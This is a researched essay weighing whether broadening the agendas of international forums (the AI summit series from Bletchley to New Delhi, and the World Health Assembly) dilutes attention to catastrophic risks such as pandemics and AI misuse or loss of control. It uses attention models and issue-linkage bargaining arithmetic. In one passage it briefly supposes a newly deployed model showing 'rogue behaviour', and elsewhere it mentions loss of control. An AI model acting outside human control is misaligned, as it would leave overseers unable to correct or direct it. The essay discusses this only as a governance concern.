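# Do broad international agendas crowd out catastrophic risks?

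## What the dispute is about

Governments that meet to deal with a rare but very large danger often take on other subjects as the meetings continue, such as jobs, trade, culture and help for poorer countries. Diplomats and researchers disagree about how this affects work on the original subject. Some think the danger then gets too little attention. Others think the added subjects bring in states that would otherwise have stayed away, and that their support is worth some loss of focus.

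The AI summits are a recent example. In November 2023 the British government brought about 100 people to Bletchley Park for a two-day AI Safety Summit. The UK Government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction to the event, lists two dangers of the most advanced AI systems as the summit's focus. One was misuse, such as using an AI model to prepare a biological or cyber attack. The other was loss of control over systems that no longer act as people intend. Officials left bias, misinformation and mass automation to other international bodies that were already addressing them.

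Fifteen months later France hosted an AI Action Summit in Paris. Its five themes, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025), included the Future of Work and Innovation and Culture, and the programme included a cultural weekend for the general public. The Indian hosts of the New Delhi summit in February 2026 set up seven working groups. One covered safe and trusted AI. The other six, according to IndiaAI's *About the Summit*, covered jobs and skills, social inclusion, science, energy-saving systems, access to computing power, and economic growth.

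Both broad and narrow summit agendas have drawn complaints. After the Paris summit, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who writes on extreme risks from AI, described in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the London security think tank RUSI, how presentations on security threats and company safety plans took place off-site, in hotels around the city. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*, about the 2023 summit, quoted Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, who thought the term "frontier model" left existing AI systems outside governance and attention. The Indian hosts' main concern was that a few countries and companies hold most of the resources for AI, which limits what the developing world can do with it.

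A *forum* is a standing body or recurring meeting where states discuss and decide matters together, such as the AI summits or the yearly assembly of the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency. *Agenda breadth* is the number and variety of subjects that a forum takes up at one time. Because variety counts, twelve items on infectious disease make a narrower agenda than five that range from vaccines to film-making.

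A *catastrophic risk* is a danger that is unlikely in any one year but could kill or harm people on a very large scale, such as a severe pandemic. Such risks are easy to postpone at a yearly meeting. If a disaster has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, delegates who put off dealing with it until next year will see nothing go wrong 99 times out of 100, even though the chance of at least one such disaster in a century is about 63 per cent (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

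*Crowding out* happens when adding subjects to an agenda causes another subject to lose time, money or commitments. Most of the difficulty is in proving the cause. A forum may do less about a danger because a new government has lost interest or because another body has taken over the work, and neither is crowding out. To show crowding out, a researcher has to compare what a forum did with what the same states would have done that year with a shorter agenda, which nobody can observe.

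### What a wider agenda can change

A wider agenda can affect at least four things that need not change together, though people on both sides often speak of them as one thing, "attention".

A broader agenda leaves less speaking time for each subject. If a meeting with sixteen working hours goes from two subjects to eight, with equal shares, each subject drops from eight hours to two. Organisers can soften this with parallel sessions or a longer programme, as the French did when they built a week of events around the summit, but a minister can attend only one session at a time. Other subjects can still come up under a narrow agenda. The chair's statement from Bletchley, which the UK Government published, records "substantive discussion" of AI's effects on society more widely.

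A subject can get an afternoon of speeches and no budget, or a steady budget and hardly any speeches. New subjects may bring their own donors and take nothing from older work, or they may fall to the same few officials, who then have less time for each. At WHO, the Director-General must report on the financial implications of every agenda item before the full Assembly considers it, so the cost of an added subject is at least visible there.

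Broad agendas can also affect the wording of agreements, but adding a topic to a text does not displace the others as it would in a meeting with limited time. In the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, and the same declaration has passages on food security, biodiversity and the digital divide. The wording weakens when negotiators give up a firm commitment to win agreement on something else, or fold a specific danger into a general aspiration. In the Paris statement, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada, safety is one of seven qualities in a priority to make AI "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy".

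A broader agenda may draw more people to a summit. In *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis for the Washington think tank CSIS, Laura Caroli put attendance at 100 people from 30 countries at Bletchley and more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries in Paris. She thought the larger number made consensus much harder to reach, though it helped France attract investment. The French government had chosen to hold a large event as well as a broad one, so the wider agenda alone cannot explain the growth.

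### Who decides what goes on the agenda

Agendas grow differently in different forums. WHO has a constitution, members and written procedures, while the AI summits have only a host.

WHO's remit was wide from the start. The constitution that 61 states signed in 1946, reprinted in WHO's *Basic documents* (2020), defines health as "complete physical, mental and social well-being". WHO's functions include fighting epidemics and improving nutrition, housing, sanitation and recreation. The World Health Assembly, where each member state has one vote, meets every year to set policy and approve the budget. It can adopt treaties by a two-thirds majority and decide most other questions by a simple majority, though delegates usually seek consensus. The Executive Board carries out the Assembly's decisions between meetings. The Assembly elects 34 states to the Board for three-year terms, and each state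 designates one member.

The Board also prepares the Assembly's provisional agenda after considering proposals from the Director-General, but WHO's *Rules of Procedure of the Health Assembly* limit its choices. It must include several standing items, such as the Director-General's annual report and the accounts, along with any item that an earlier Assembly ordered it to include or that a member state proposes. A state proposing an item must send an explanatory memorandum at least four weeks before the Board meets. According to WHO's *Template for the explanatory memorandum for the inclusion of items*, this requirement dates from a rule change by the 2019 Assembly. The Board may recommend that the Assembly defer an item proposed by a member state.

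A state can still ask for a supplementary item up to six days before a regular session of the World Health Assembly opens, although a proposal for new WHO activities normally needs six weeks' notice. A General Committee of 25 delegates reviews the late requests, divides the agenda items between the two main committees, and can suggest postponing some of them. The Assembly adopts the agenda soon after the session opens.

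One government can therefore add a subject by submitting a memorandum, but discussing it takes up everyone's session time. Removing a subject requires other governments to agree and to offend the state that wanted it, so the agenda will probably lengthen. In notes of a 2019 meeting with the Board's officers, WHO (2019) recorded the Director-General's concern at an "unprecedented number of additional items" for a single Board session.

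Subjects crowded off the World Health Assembly's formal agenda can still be discussed at side events, which can also be a way onto the agenda. Kickbusch and Szabo (2014), in *A new governance space for health*, also called the formal agenda overloaded and described how states and other groups had turned to side events instead. Dozens took place around the 2013 Assembly, on subjects that included the H7N9 strain of bird flu, universal health coverage and antimicrobial resistance (the spread of germs that drugs no longer kill). The event on antimicrobial resistance drew an overflowing audience, and member states then asked for the subject to be a priority in 2014.

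The AI summits have no constitution, no fixed membership and no standing agenda items that a new host must carry over. Bletchley was followed by a meeting in Seoul in May 2024, which South Korea and Britain chaired together, and then by summits in Paris and New Delhi. The next is in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, and Swissinfo (2026) reports that the United Arab Emirates will host in 2028. Each host consults in its own way. France had a steering committee of some 30 countries and international institutions, while India chaired every working group itself with co-chairs from abroad, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Global Technology Summit Innovation Dialogue 2025 Report*. The Swiss cabinet set the strategic direction for Geneva on 12 August 2026. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists two priorities, AI as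 a driver of prosperity and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI.

A summit agenda can therefore change completely from one host to the next, in either direction, whereas WHO's builds up item by item. But hosts have limited control over the outcome. No vote binds the participants, so each government decides whether to sign the final statement, and a host that wants many signatures has to write a text that many can accept. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a policy briefing by researchers from universities, think tanks and the AI company Google DeepMind, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) considered other ways to settle the agenda, such as an international steering committee or joint planning by three successive hosts. They preferred joint planning, with each host making the final decision on what its own summit produces.

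### Two claims that evidence could test

Both sides make predictions, but seldom in a form that anyone could check. More exactly, the crowding-out claim is that a forum that adds subjects to its agenda does less about a catastrophic risk than it would have done without them. Evidence for this would be a fall in the hours, funds or firm commitments given to the risk soon after the new subjects were added, with the same governments still in office, and a steeper fall where the agenda had widened most. The claim would be doubtful if work on the risk was already shrinking before the agenda widened, or if forums with long agendas kept that work up.

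The rival claim is that adding subjects brings in states that later support action on the catastrophic risk. For this to happen, states have to join because of the added subjects and then back something on the danger itself that requires them to spend money or give up freedom of action, such as a contribution to a fund or a treaty obligation. By Caroli's count, 61 countries and regional blocs signed the Paris statement, compared with 29 for Bletchley, but the Paris text dealt mostly with access to AI, work and the environment. The signatures are some evidence that a broad agenda attracts states, but almost no evidence that these states will support measures against misuse or loss of control.

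The two claims can also both be true. Suppose ten states in a narrow forum each agree to spend 100 million dollars a year on disease surveillance, while under a wider agenda forty states take part but each agrees to spend only 50 million. Every original member spends half as much, but the total doubles from 1 billion to 2 billion. Whether that is a good exchange depends on the danger. An outbreak can begin in almost any country, so a gap in surveillance anywhere is a problem for everyone. The most capable AI systems come from companies in very few countries, and pledges from forty other governments cannot replace a missing pledge from a state where those companies work. Partly for this reason, some people reject the choice and want separate tracks. Velasco and colleagues want a core group of leading AI states and companies to deal with advanced AI, and a wider group for its public benefits.

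Few studies test either claim directly, because there are few forums to compare and governments tend to widen an agenda when their priorities are changing anyway. Only four AI summits have taken place, for example, and the United States changed president between the second and the third. Most of the evidence comes from related research on how legislatures and organisations divide their attention and how negotiators trade one issue against another. The rest comes from a few cases: the Pandemic Agreement that the World Health Assembly adopted in 2025, the AI summits, and the treatment of biosecurity (measures against the theft, misuse or deliberate release of dangerous organisms) in health bodies and under the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans germ weapons.

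## The case that a broad agenda crowds out catastrophic risk

Shortly before the New Delhi summit, Nicolas Miailhe, a co-founder of AI Safety Connect, which organises international dialogue on AI governance, worried that "this broadening leads to a dilution of what was started at Bletchley". Miailhe thought a good consultant would have told the hosts to push one theme, or perhaps two, rather than the seven they had. *India's AI summit is trying to do too much*, the article in the AI policy publication Transformer that quoted Miailhe, was harsher. It described the event as "trying to be everything to everyone", with AI safety "just one among many" subjects. Abhishek Singh, one of the lead organisers, disagreed that the summit lacked focus and called the agenda "quite wide and comprehensive".

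"Dilution" can mean that delegates have less time for catastrophic risks, that these risks lose out to subjects with more supporters, that "safety" has come to mean something else, or that the governments that matter most have stopped talking. Each is a separate argument and relies on an assumption that may hold in some forums but not others.

### Limited time

In 1988 the sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk published a model of how social problems gain and lose public attention. In the model, problems compete in "public arenas", such as legislatures, newspapers and professional societies. Each arena has a "carrying capacity", the number of problems it can handle at once, because staff, money and airtime are limited. The public also has limits, including its "surplus compassion", the concern people have left for causes beyond their own affairs. So when one problem gains attention,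 one or more others lose it. Onono, Rutherford and colleagues (2020), in *Political prioritization and the competing definitions of adolescent pregnancy in Kenya*, applied the model to health policy and called this a zero-sum game.

If a yearly meeting of 40 working hours divided its time equally, ten subjects would get four hours each and forty would get one hour each. Shares are seldom equal, because some subjects have more delegations pressing for them. Suppose the hours are divided in proportion to support, with a weight of 1 for a pandemic item, 2 for each of eight ordinary subjects and 3 for the host's favourite. The weights add up to 20, so the pandemic item gets two hours, each ordinary subject four and the favourite six. With thirty more ordinary subjects, the weights add up to 80, so the pandemic item gets 30 minutes, each ordinary subject an hour and the favourite an hour and a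 half.

Every original item, including the pandemic one, has lost three quarters of its time. The loss harms the pandemic item more, because negotiations need a minimum amount of time to be useful. If delegates need 45 minutes to get through a draft, the pandemic item is the only one of the forty without enough time.

A subject that starts to lose ground may also go on losing it. Castaldo, Venturini and colleagues (2020), in *Junk News Bubbles*, a study of online media, put Hilgartner and Bosk's model into equations. Each subject has a share of the total attention, and the shares always add up to one. Leaving aside random noise, and a correction that stops shares from going below zero, the rule is:

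next share = present share + α × (present share − previous share)

Here α is the strength of the preference for whatever is trending. With α at one half, a subject that has fallen from 10 per cent to 8 per cent drops to 7 per cent in the next round and 6.5 per cent in the round after. Castaldo and colleagues deliberately left the seriousness of the problem out of the rule, along with shocks such as wars and earthquakes, and they call the result a toy model that is not meant to be fitted to data. A ministerial meeting is not much like a social network, but organisers who based each programme on which sessions had gained or lost delegates the year before would produce much the same decline.

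In *The Politics of Attention*, a study of how the US government chooses which problems to address, Jones and Baumgartner (2005) describe a threshold of strength that a warning must reach before officials act on it. The threshold depends on what else officials are dealing with, so a warning that would lead to action in a quiet year can fail in a crowded one, even though nobody has decided that the problem matters less. This particularly disadvantages rare catastrophes, whose early warnings are usually faint and open to dispute.

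The argument holds only if total attention stays roughly fixed, which is not always the case. Jones and Baumgartner found that Congress held far more hearings in some decades than in others. In *The rise and fall of global health issues*, Smith, Shiffman and colleagues (2021) found that COVID-19 did not consistently displace HIV/AIDS, diabetes or Alzheimer's disease in 2020. *Competing for a Finite Pool of Attention in Social Media* (2026) reports that topics on social media sometimes share attention instead of competing for it.

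A more important assumption is that nobody has reserved time for the risk. If delegates in the example set aside four hours for the pandemic item, the other 39 subjects can have 55 minutes each, only five minutes less than with equal shares. Such reservations are common. *The influence of conflict on agenda setting in the US Congress* (Policy & Politics, 2024) notes that legislators schedule some issues to come up at intervals so that they are sure to get attention at some point. The World Health Assembly has standing items, but a new AI summit host inherits none.

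Technical committees offer another kind of protection. Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006), in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, use the economist Herbert Simon's distinction between serial processing, in which an organisation takes one or a few issues at a time, and parallel processing, in which it handles many at once. Congress and the presidency work serially on high-profile issues, while separate communities of specialists deal with thousands of others in parallel. A long ministerial agenda would do little harm to a group of virologists who meet separately all year. But specialists left to themselves mostly make small adjustments, and large policy changes tend to come when an issue reaches the top level. Even a catastrophic risk with a good committee could therefore fail to get a new treaty or a large fund if ministers never have time for it.

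### Why rare dangers attract little support

Rare dangers often begin with a low weight, as the pandemic item in the example did. In *The tragedy of the uncommons*, Jonathan Wiener (2016), a law professor at Duke University who earlier worked on environmental policy at the White House, argues that people misjudge and mismanage catastrophes so rare that nobody can learn from experience. He gives three main causes: the "unavailability heuristic", "mass numbing" and "underdeterrence". The problem differs from the "tragedy of the commons", in which users of a shared resource such as a fishery each take too much and ruin it for everyone, because communities that share a resource can learn from bad years and agree on limits.

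The first comes from how people estimate probabilities. They tend to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Yudkowsky (2008), in a chapter on errors in judging global risks, gives a standard example. Most people think more English words begin with R than have R as their third letter. The reverse is true, but words that begin with R are easier to recall. Wiener's "unavailability" is the same habit applied to events with no examples to recall, which people therefore treat as less likely than they are.

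Singh defended the New Delhi agenda with a similar argument, telling Transformer that the organisers knew about the risks but that "the worst has not come true" over the previous two years. Two years without a catastrophe are weak evidence against the risk, because most years pass without one even when the risk is real.

But rarity alone does not make people complacent. Yudkowsky also cites a 1978 study in which people greatly overestimated how often rare causes of death occur. People's reactions seem to depend on whether the event leaves a strong impression. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025), a paper on insurance for the most advanced AI, people overestimate the chance of vivid events, underestimate the chance of less vivid ones, and in general buy too little insurance against unlikely disasters. So pandemic prevention could have plenty of support in the years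 after an outbreak. Wiener's explanation fits loss of control over AI better, since there is no past disaster to remember.

The second cause is numbing, in which people's concern does not grow in proportion to the harm. The death of one child they can picture may move them more than a forecast of ten million deaths, and that forecast does not move them ten times as much as a forecast of one million. Arithmetic of Compassion's *Why Do We Ignore Existential Risks* (2019) connects this with a tendency to decide by feeling. Such decisions depend on emotional memories, which nobody has of an unprecedented disaster. A health assembly delegate who wants more money for cancer care can invite a patient to speak, but one who wants it for pandemic preparedness cannot invite the victims of a future pandemic.

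Wiener's third cause is that legal liability is too weak a deterrent, because nobody can pay more in damages than they own. Suppose a company with assets of 10 billion dollars runs a 1 per cent risk of causing a trillion dollars of damage. The expected damage is 10 billion dollars, but the company's own expected loss is only 1 per cent of its assets, or 100 million. Liability therefore gives it a reason to spend only a hundredth of what the risk would justify. A government that neglects its disease surveillance has even less to fear from liability, because its neighbours are unlikely to win damages for an epidemic that crosses the border.

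Rare catastrophes also lack an organised constituency. Many ordinary subjects have what Hilgartner and Bosk call "communities of operatives", networks of people who promote a particular problem, such as patients' associations, industries or trade unions. Politicians have little incentive to make up for the lack of a constituency for rare catastrophes, because they are very unlikely to face scrutiny later for having ignored an exotic risk, according to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), a legal paper on hazardous scientific experiments.

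Jones and Baumgartner found that congressional committees held more hearings on the economy when voters told pollsters they were anxious about it, and that the actual state of the economy had no separate effect. Hearings on crime, however, rose with the rate of violent crime whether or not the public named crime as the country's main problem, so legislators can sometimes respond to an indicator without public pressure. A rare catastrophe is unlikely to prompt hearings either way, because few voters mention it and the yearly number of disasters is nearly always zero.

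Pandemics show where Wiener's argument is incomplete. Memories of COVID-19 were fresh in 2024, yet *Analysing the engagement with pandemic preparedness, prevention and response*, a study of English-language party manifestos from that year, found 33 that did not mention the subject. The researchers suspected that voters were tired of the pandemic and preferred optimistic messages. If so, a recent disaster can be an unpopular topic because people remember it. Earlier outbreaks had a similar aftermath. Governments step up their work in an emergency and withdraw resources once the immediate threat subsides, a pattern named in the title of a medical editorial, *Breaking the cycle of panic and neglect* (2025). *The Evolution of Vigilance and Its Atrophy Preceding the COVID-19 Global Pandemic* (Witek and Schwartz, 2022) traced how preparedness programmes in Canada eroded before 2020.

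These cases support the crowding-out claim but also complicate it, because they show that governments neglect rare dangers at home, where no international agenda is involved. If the underlying problem is that voters and ministers do not care enough, a forum with a short agenda could also be poorly attended or underfunded. A narrow forum would help mainly by changing who decides. Wiener observes that experts worry more than the public about rare catastrophes, while the public usually worries more about dangers that people have lived through. A meeting of specialists would therefore give the risk more weight than a general assembly of ministers would. Wiener does not think every frightening scenario deserves priority, though, because precautions against one catastrophe can increase the risk of another.

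### When "safety" means something else

A broad agenda can crowd out catastrophic risk even if "safety" stays on the programme. At Bletchley, the word referred mainly to misuse and loss of control. In New Delhi, Transformer reports, the working group on safe and trusted AI planned a shared collection of tools for testing AI systems and reducing bias, among other things. Reducing bias is a reasonable part of making AI safe and trusted, but a government that contributed only tools against bias could truthfully report that it had supported AI safety. Counting how often the summit's documents used the word "safety" would not reveal the change.

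In a commentary for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Trisha Ray imagined an AI system that advises small farmers. A system trained to be right on average can fail in extreme weather, and Ray warned that a confident but wrong forecast could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm", a phrase from the Bletchley declaration, which Ray had quoted earlier. "Catastrophic" is a fair word for a family that loses its harvest. But the remedy is a system that flags uncertain forecasts, which would do nothing to stop someone from using a model to prepare a biological attack.

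Ray thought safety was essential to all the other themes, and that the organisers should build it into each of them rather than make it one theme among seven. That might well produce better farming software. But while every working group would be responsible for safety in its own field, none would be responsible for a catastrophe that didn't belong to any particular field.

Onono and colleagues found a comparable confusion in Kenya when they interviewed 14 people from government, charities and other organisations about teenage pregnancy. Health officials saw something to prevent and treat, politicians saw a loss to the economy, and cultural and religious groups saw a moral failing. The resulting policies clashed. Kenya had proposed to lower the age of consent from 18 to 16 while still denying that age group contraceptive advice and services. Yet Onono and colleagues recommended a definition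 that all these groups could share and that tied teenage pregnancy to social and economic issues already on the agenda, rather than a narrower one. This is closer to the Indian approach than to the British one.

The complaint about "safety" also assumes that the word once had an agreed meaning. The British hosts chose the narrow sense, and it had critics from the start. The meaning shifts most easily in a series of summits with a new host each time. If a treaty defined the word, the parties would have to reopen the text to change the definition.

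### Who will talk in a large meeting

According to Transformer, only the United States and China can build the most advanced AI models. Lucia Velasco, whose policy briefing on the summits proposed a core group and a wider one, asked what incentive an "AI superpower" would have to discuss national security with a country far behind in AI development. If a newly deployed model had shown signs of rogue behaviour, Velasco said, it "wouldn't make sense" to discuss the case with every country.

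Part of the difficulty is that secrets are harder to keep in larger meetings. If each delegation independently has a 2 per cent chance of leaking what it hears, the chance of at least one leak is about 10 per cent with five delegations (1 − 0.98⁵) and about 87 per cent with a hundred. A government that knows this will bring a prepared speech to the larger meeting and discuss the details of its models' weaknesses elsewhere.

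Strictly, this argument is about the number of states, not the number of subjects. The two often grow together, because a host that adds jobs and development to the programme has reason to invite the countries most concerned with them. But a small group could discuss many subjects, and a large one could discuss a single danger. Officials from a few governments can also hold a closed session in the same city as a large summit, which may give them an excuse to travel. The harm comes if the summit replaces the closed session or takes up the time of the few senior people who could attend both.

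The added subjects can also deter a government from joining an agreement. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, in the RUSI commentary on Paris, reported wide speculation that the United States refused to sign the summit statement partly because of its language on diversity and inclusion. He thought that a programme combining extreme risks with faster AI development and social inclusion would increase tensions between the groups behind each cause and produce weak results on all of them. Talks limited to the most advanced models would require less of the American government, which opposed economy-wide regulation, and so would be more likely to win its support.

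That assumes that the United States objected to the additions and would have accepted the original subject. Ó hÉigeartaigh's own account gives some reason to doubt this. The Times had reported that the United States did not want the Paris statement to mention existential risk, the environment or the United Nations, and Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety.

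## The case that a broad agenda builds support

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment, attended all four AI summits and took a milder view of New Delhi than Miailhe did. In *From Bletchley Park to Delhi and What Comes Next*, a Carnegie India podcast episode, Nidhi Singh and Cuéllar (2026) discussed whether the conversation had matured or lost coherence as it moved from extreme risks to subjects such as crop yields. Cuéllar placed himself "in the middle" but argued mostly for the added subjects. He said that unless the talks deal with what people in different countries stand to gain from a technology, "you cannot really have a global conversation about risks and governance". In its notes to the episode, Carnegie went further than he had on air and called the New Delhi discussions "not a dilution of the AI safety agenda". Cuéllar still worried about loss of control,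 and said governments could not yet be sure that every dangerous model gets tested before release.

Abhishek Singh, the organiser in New Delhi, told Transformer that the safety of frontier models would "remain on the table", though "the conversations have moved on from Bletchley Park". One of his main goals was to widen access to computing power, data and algorithms, especially for the Global South (mostly the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America). He also wanted AI companies to share data on how people use their systems, so governments could plan training for workers.

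Two other people Transformer interviewed were more concerned with the Global South's limited role in AI safety. Niki Iliadis of The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, said AI safety "has not done a good job" of bringing those countries in, "which is a flaw". Rachel Adams, who founded the Global Centre on AI Governance in South Africa, thought mainstream discussions of safety had taken too little account of those countries' expertise and circumstances. A UN advisory body looked at seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries belonged to all of them and 118 belonged to none.

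Supporters of broad agendas make two kinds of argument. Some expect states to trade concessions on one subject for gains on another. Others expect that taking part will make states more willing to act on catastrophic risks, even without such trades.

### Trading one subject for another

*Issue linkage* means negotiating two or more subjects together so that a party can concede on one in return for a gain on another. Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, used the economics of exchange to explain linkages that leave both sides better off. They thought most of the well-known proposals of their time were meant instead to use power in one area to win concessions in another. The Nixon administration, for example, got Japan to restrict its textile exports by tying the issue to the return of Okinawa, which American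 forces still occupied.

Suppose rich and poor states are negotiating about pandemics. A prevention agreement, under which every country monitors farms and markets for new diseases, is worth +6 to the rich states and −2 to the poor ones, which would have to spend scarce money on it. An agreement to share vaccines is worth −3 to the rich states and +5 to the poor. Each agreement would fail on its own because one side would lose, but a package of both is worth +3 to each side. A similar exchange was central to the negotiations on the Pandemic Agreement.

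| Agreement | Rich states | Poor states |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention alone | +6 | −2 |
| Vaccine sharing alone | −3 | +5 |
| Both together | +3 | +3 |
| Both, plus a third subject worth −4 and +1 | −1 | +4 |

Payments could achieve the same result. If the rich states paid the poor ones 3 to accept the prevention agreement, the rich would end up with +3 and the poor with +1, with no need to link the agreement to vaccines. But governments seldom make such payments, according to *Linking Trade Policy to Non-Trade Issues* (Conconi 2018), a survey of the economic research. *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage*, a paper on how to draw more countries into an agreement, describes payments and linkage as probably the two most popular proposals for doing so.

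Suppose the deal also includes a hospital fund that wastes most of its money, costing the rich states 4 and giving the poor states only 1. The rich states end up with −1 and walk away, and the poor states lose the +3 they could have had. The poor states would be better off dropping the fund or halving it, which would leave the rich states with +1. That may be hard if some delegations came mainly for the fund and the forum decides by consensus.

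In general, negotiators can add a subject to the package as long as every party's total stays above zero. Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, studied such moves in various international cases using the "zone of possible agreement", the set of deals that every party prefers to no deal. Adding a subject or a party can create or enlarge that zone, but it can also shrink or destroy it. Sebenius also warned of unforeseen complexity and the burden of the bargaining itself, neither of which appears in the table.

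A broad agenda can contribute to long delays. The conference that wrote the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea lasted from 1973 to 1982. In a 1991 article quoted in the blog post *Sebenius on climate change* (2011), Sebenius wrote that four features of the talks had "virtually guaranteed" their length: nearly universal participation, decisions by consensus, a comprehensive agenda and a commitment to a single package deal. Such a delay may be tolerable for fishing limits, but a pandemic could begin before talks that long were finished.

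The Uruguay Round of trade talks, which ran from 1986 to 1994, was also slow, but it led to the World Trade Organization. The participants decided at the outset that they would have to accept most of the resulting agreements as a whole, so no state could take the tariff cuts and refuse the rules on investment and intellectual property.

A long agenda builds support this way only if the issues are settled together, and nothing guarantees that they will be. If the states in the example agreed on vaccines this year and left prevention for next year, the poor states would already have their +5 from vaccines and no reason to accept −2 on prevention. Conconi describes a similar result for trade and pollution. A country that exports polluting goods prefers to settle free trade first, because it then enters the pollution talks in a stronger position. The AI summits involve no exchange of this kind.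 A government can sign a declaration because it wants the passages on computing power, without taking on any obligation on safety.

### Keeping a bargain

No authority above the states can enforce most treaties, so even a good bargain can collapse if each side would do better by breaking it. Spagnolo (2001), in *Issue Linkage, Credible Delegation, and Policy Cooperation*, modelled two countries that face the same issues year after year. On each issue, both do well if both cooperate, but either can do better for a while by cheating. If one cheats, the other stops cooperating for good.

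Spagnolo calls the loss from this punishment, minus the gain from cheating, the *enforcing power* on a subject. Say that cooperation pays X a year, a year of cheating pays Y, and every later year pays N. Then:

enforcing power = δ/(1 − δ) × (X − N) − (Y − X)

Here δ is the weight a government gives to next year's benefits compared with this year's. If δ is 0.8, δ/(1 − δ) equals 4, so losing 1 a year forever, starting next year, counts as a loss of 4 today.

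Suppose that prompt reporting of outbreaks is worth 3 a year to each country, that hiding an outbreak is worth 10 in that year, and that a world without reporting is worth 2 a year. Suppose also that governments count the future losses from a broken agreement as four times the annual loss. A government that hides an outbreak then gains 7 and loses 4, so the enforcing power is −3 and an agreement on reporting would break down. A trade agreement is worth 6 a year, cheating on it is worth 8 in that year, and a trade war is worth 4 a year. Cheating on trade gains 2 and loses 8, so the enforcing power is +6. If the countries agree to end both agreements when anyone breaks either, a government that means to cheat may as well cheat on both. It would gain 9 and lose 12, so the enforcing power for the pair is +3. Both agreements hold because the surplus on trade is larger than the shortfall on reporting.

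Linking does not always help. Conconi notes that linking two identical, unrelated issues doubles both the temptation to cheat and the punishment, so it changes nothing. If the trade agreement had only 2 to spare instead of 6, the total would be −1, and the countries would have to loosen its terms or risk losing both agreements. Limão's *Trade Policy, Cross-Border Externalities and Lobbies* reaches a similar conclusion about trade and environmental policy. When a government's interests in the two are independent, linking them strengthens cooperation on the one that was harder to enforce and weakens it on the other.

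Subjects can also affect each other. Spagnolo calls two subjects substitutes when a gain on one matters less to a government that has already gained on the other. Cheating on both then brings less than the two separate gains combined, while losing cooperation on both hurts more than the two separate losses would, so linking them deters cheating even better. With complements, cheating on both at once brings an especially large gain. In the abstract of an earlier version, *Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation*, Spagnolo suggested that linking complements would weaken enforcement. The 2001 paper is more favourable to linking them, on the grounds that a government can cheat on both at once whether or not an agreement links them. A single grand agreement is therefore usually still the best design.

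The exception depends on who controls each policy. A government can hand reporting to an independent health agency and trade to another body, and if neither can cheat in the other's field, the government cannot cheat on both at once. Linking the two subjects can do harm if it rules out this arrangement and the subjects are complements with similar enforcing power, which leaves little surplus to move from one to the other. Cooperation is stronger when governments can have both linkage and independent agencies than with either alone.

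Spagnolo remarked that diplomats seem to believe the opposite, since they have separate agreements on whales and on the gases that damage the ozone layer. But his model has only two countries and leaves out the costs of bureaucracy and complexity, which are much of what critics of broad agendas object to.

Linkage might also bring in states that would rather rely on other people's efforts. A country that does nothing to prevent outbreaks is still safer when its neighbours do, whereas a vaccine-sharing scheme can turn non-members away. Linking the two gives the country a reason to sign up for prevention. Currarini and Marchiori (2022), in *Issue linkage*, found that linking independent subjects leaves countries worse off overall unless members can keep almost all of the attractive benefit to themselves. Vaccine sharing would probably not meet that condition, because refusing doses to a non-member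 during an epidemic would be hard to defend and might let the disease spread back. They also found that cooperation grew more generally, and welfare rose, when the linked subjects reinforced each other.

### Rules that other states will have to carry out

Without a package deal, the case for a broad AI summit has to rest on something other than trades. One argument, about legitimacy, is that governments are more willing to carry out rules they helped to make. Sumaya Nur Adan set it out in *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions*, written for the research organisation GovAI shortly before the Bletchley summit. Adan accepted that small groups reach agreement faster and that few countries host the leading companies, but argued that abilities only a few countries have today will spread as AI becomes cheaper to develop. Adan's example was software for designing biological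 molecules, which needs comparatively little computing power. If one country failed to stop the publication of a tool useful for making weapons, the effects could be worldwide.

Countries outside the early talks will eventually have to enforce rules of their own. Adan thought they would be more committed if they had been involved from the start. She also thought an early agreement among a few countries might have features that others later found unacceptable, especially a focus on limiting the spread of dangerous technology, which poorer countries may see as a threat to their development. Countries that stayed outside might join a rival group, and China had already announced an AI study group within BRICS, the bloc named after Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa.

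Johnson and Urpelainen (2012), in *A Strategic Theory of Regime Integration and Separation*, offer a reason why such countries might insist on a single forum. They argue that states merge negotiations on two subjects mainly to stop work on one from damaging the other, and they test this on environmental agreements. On this view, a government that expects safety rules to restrict its access to AI would want to discuss safety and access together.

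Adan's evidence that exclusion causes failure is less convincing. She cites two agreements led by rich countries, the Multilateral Agreement on Investment and the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement, and says that both seem to have faltered because they left others out. But the decisive refusals came from within the negotiating parties. France pulled out of the investment negotiations in 1998, and the European Parliament voted down the anti-counterfeiting agreement in 2012. Resentment among excluded countries may also have played a part.

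A forum devoted only to rules on biological design software could include Kenya and Brazil by asking them to help write those rules, but they might not come. Transformer reports that catastrophic AI risks are not high on the agenda of most developing countries, which worry more about access to the technology. *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026), a policy brief from South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, describes the achievement of the New Delhi summit as putting those countries' own priorities at the centre. By March 2026, 92 countries had signed the summit's declaration.

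Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, researchers and campaigners, links participation to safety more directly in *Building Momentum*, written after the summit. It describes collaboration across all the world's AI centres as the only workable way to reach consistent safety standards. That is plausible for standards that thousands of developers will have to apply, but less plausible for decisions about the few most advanced models.

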